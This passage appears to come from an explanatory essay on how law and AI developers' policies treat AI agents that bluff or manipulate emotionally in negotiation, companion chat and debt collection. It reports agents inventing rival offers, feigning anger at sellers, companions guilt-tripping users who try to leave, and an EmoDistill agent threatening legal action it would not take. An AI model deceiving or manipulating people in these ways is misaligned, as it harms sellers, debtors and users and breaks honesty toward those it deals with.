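The Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, so the rule can cover tactics that an agent learned in training. If the retailer's agent invents a rival buyer, the retailer can't defend itself by saying that nobody told the agent to do so.

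A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The agency has long held that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. That view is almost the opposite of the Commission's reading of the AI Act, and would let the agency count the whole $20 million. But the agency has limited staff and usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It also acts against businesses, so it wouldn't pursue an agent working for a private buyer.

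California and New York have laws on companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. Legislators dropped an earlier provision against unpredictable rewards that keep people using a chatbot.

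New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a similar safety procedure and regular reminders that the companion is not human. The state's attorney general enforces it. Both laws exclude ordinary customer service bots, so neither would apply to the laptop agent. Neither law directly forbids a companion from pleading with a user who wants to leave.

Washington's HB 2225, from 2026, comes closer. It targets "manipulative engagement techniques" used on minors, such as a chatbot simulating loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a young user tries to end the conversation. De Freitas and colleagues found these tactics, among others, in companion apps.

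Such rules are unusual. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, reports that legislators in nearly every US state have introduced bills on chatbot safety in the past two years, most of which rely on disclosing to users that they are talking to a chatbot. Michal Luria, a researcher she interviewed, objects that nearly all users already know this, and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond. The Californian sellers who gave in to a program that expressed anger are some evidence for Luria's view.

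An older California law, the BOT Act, is more relevant to haggling. It prohibits using a bot online to mislead people about whether it is human in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale. An operator can comply by telling people they are talking to a bot, and the law doesn't regulate what the bot says after that.

Debt collection has a much stricter rule. The federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act bars collectors from threatening any action they don't intend to take, whether the threat sounds furious or polite. An agent in *EmoDistill* warned of imminent legal escalation. It would break this rule if a collection firm used it on consumers without intending to go to court.

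### China's rules on humanlike AI

China addresses emotional manipulation more directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on humanlike interactive AI in December 2025 and finalized them in April 2026. The measures bar providers from using emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. The draft also prohibited providers from making psychological control or addiction a design goal, and required companion services to let users leave without obstruction.

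The measures concern services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. A companion that begs its user to stay is a clear target. An agent that sends three angry messages to a stranger selling a laptop probably would not count, and the seller isn't really the agent's user. A retailer's sales agent that has a name and a life story and often sounds hurt would more plausibly count.

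The wording avoids some of the problems of European law, since it explicitly covers emotional manipulation and doesn't set a high threshold of harm. But "unreasonable decisions" leaves the regulator a lot of discretion. Paying $20 too much for a laptop, for example, may not count as unreasonable, because people make slightly bad decisions like that all the time.

### What people may bluff about

Human negotiators have a good deal of freedom to mislead each other. In American law, fraud usually requires a false statement about a material fact, and courts generally don't treat a negotiator's stated limit as a material fact. The American Bar Association's model rules similarly forbid lawyers to lie to others about material facts, but add that people don't ordinarily take statements about an acceptable price as statements of fact. A buyer with $480 to spend can therefore say "I can't go above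 $430".

Inventing facts is riskier. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.*, a Massachusetts case from 1952, a landlord persuaded a tenant to pay a higher rent by falsely claiming to have an offer from somebody else. The court allowed the tenant to sue for deceit. By the same reasoning, "another seller has offered me this laptop for $420" could be fraudulent if there is no such seller. "I'm about to buy elsewhere" falls somewhere between the two, because it describes an intention but suggests that a real alternative exists.

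The law restricts feigned emotion even less. Nobody can sue a car buyer merely for pretending to be furious. A court may cancel a contract if one side made improper threats or abused a relationship of trust, but someone who merely acts annoyed with a stranger has done neither.

Fraud normally requires that somebody knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. If an agent learned to invent rival offers, its operator may never have known, but the operator can still be liable on other grounds. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held the airline liable for negligence, which doesn't require an intention to deceive.

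### Whether agents should have to be more honest

One argument against a stricter standard is that an agent only speaks for its owner. If a buyer can bluff in person or through a lawyer, it seems odd to forbid the same sentence when a program writes it. The rule would also put the buyer at a disadvantage to sellers who bluff. In the earlier example, giving up the empty threat to leave would cost the owner an average of $20 per sale.

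But the seller would gain that $20, so the rule would move money between them without destroying any. An honest agent could also bargain hard by opening low, refusing to reveal its limit and waiting, as the most successful agents in the price experiments did. The rule would only stop it from making false statements.

The case for treating AI agents differently from people depends mostly on why the law tolerates bluffing. It does so on the assumption that both sides expect bluffing and are roughly able to deal with it. A person who sells one laptop a year isn't evenly matched with an agent that has practised on thousands of simulated sellers. The law can also leave bluffing alone because people limit it themselves, out of embarrassment or guilt, but a trained agent has no such limits unless somebody adds them.

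Enforcement would also be easier than with people, because an operator can keep an agent's logs and rerun its negotiations to see whether it leaves when a seller refuses. Nobody can check a human car buyer's intentions that way.

A ban on all insincere emotion would go too far, because it would remove harmless courtesy along with threats. If the objection is that a program has no feelings, "I'm happy to help" is as false as "I'm furious". A narrower rule could forbid agents run by businesses from misstating what they will do or what alternatives they have. Legislators have already written something like this for debt collectors, though applying it to ordinary haggling would be new.

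### What the developers forbid

The large AI companies have their own rules, which in some respects are stricter than the law.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets *critical capability levels*, at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions. A model reaches the level for manipulation if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this level.

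Google takes precautions when a model reaches the level, but the level doesn't forbid any particular message, so a model well below it could still cheat laptop sellers. Google also runs the tests itself. Akbulut and colleagues later published the methods behind the Gemini 3 Pro results and added figures, missing from the original reports, on how often the model used manipulative cues.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, focuses more on everyday conversations. It forbids the model from steering users towards an agenda of its own through psychological manipulation or by hiding relevant facts. It also forbids using the models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, which could cover the retailer with a million customers. But its honesty rules are mainly about the user. In the laptop sale, the user is the buyer, so the document gives less guidance on what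 the agent owes the seller.

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should appeal to someone's emotions only when the appeal is "accurate and relevant", and should basically never lie to anyone it deals with. When negotiating, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party, though it doesn't have to represent that party's interests. If Claude were acting for a buyer, making an empty threat to leave or falsely claiming that it could go no higher would break these rules, even if the seller lost nothing. This standard is stricter than the one the law sets for human buyers.

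The Model Spec and the constitution are instructions for models, and the companies use them in training. Businesses that use the models agree by contract to follow separate usage policies. OpenAI's policies, for example, prohibit using its services to manipulate or deceive people. A company can suspend a customer that breaks its policies, but only if it finds out, and a seller who has lost $40 to a bluff is unlikely to report it. The companies mostly test compliance themselves.

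None of these documents binds a company that trains its own model. *EmoDistill* shows that a small model can be trained at very little cost to press debtors. A company that did the same would have to follow the law, but no developer's constitution.
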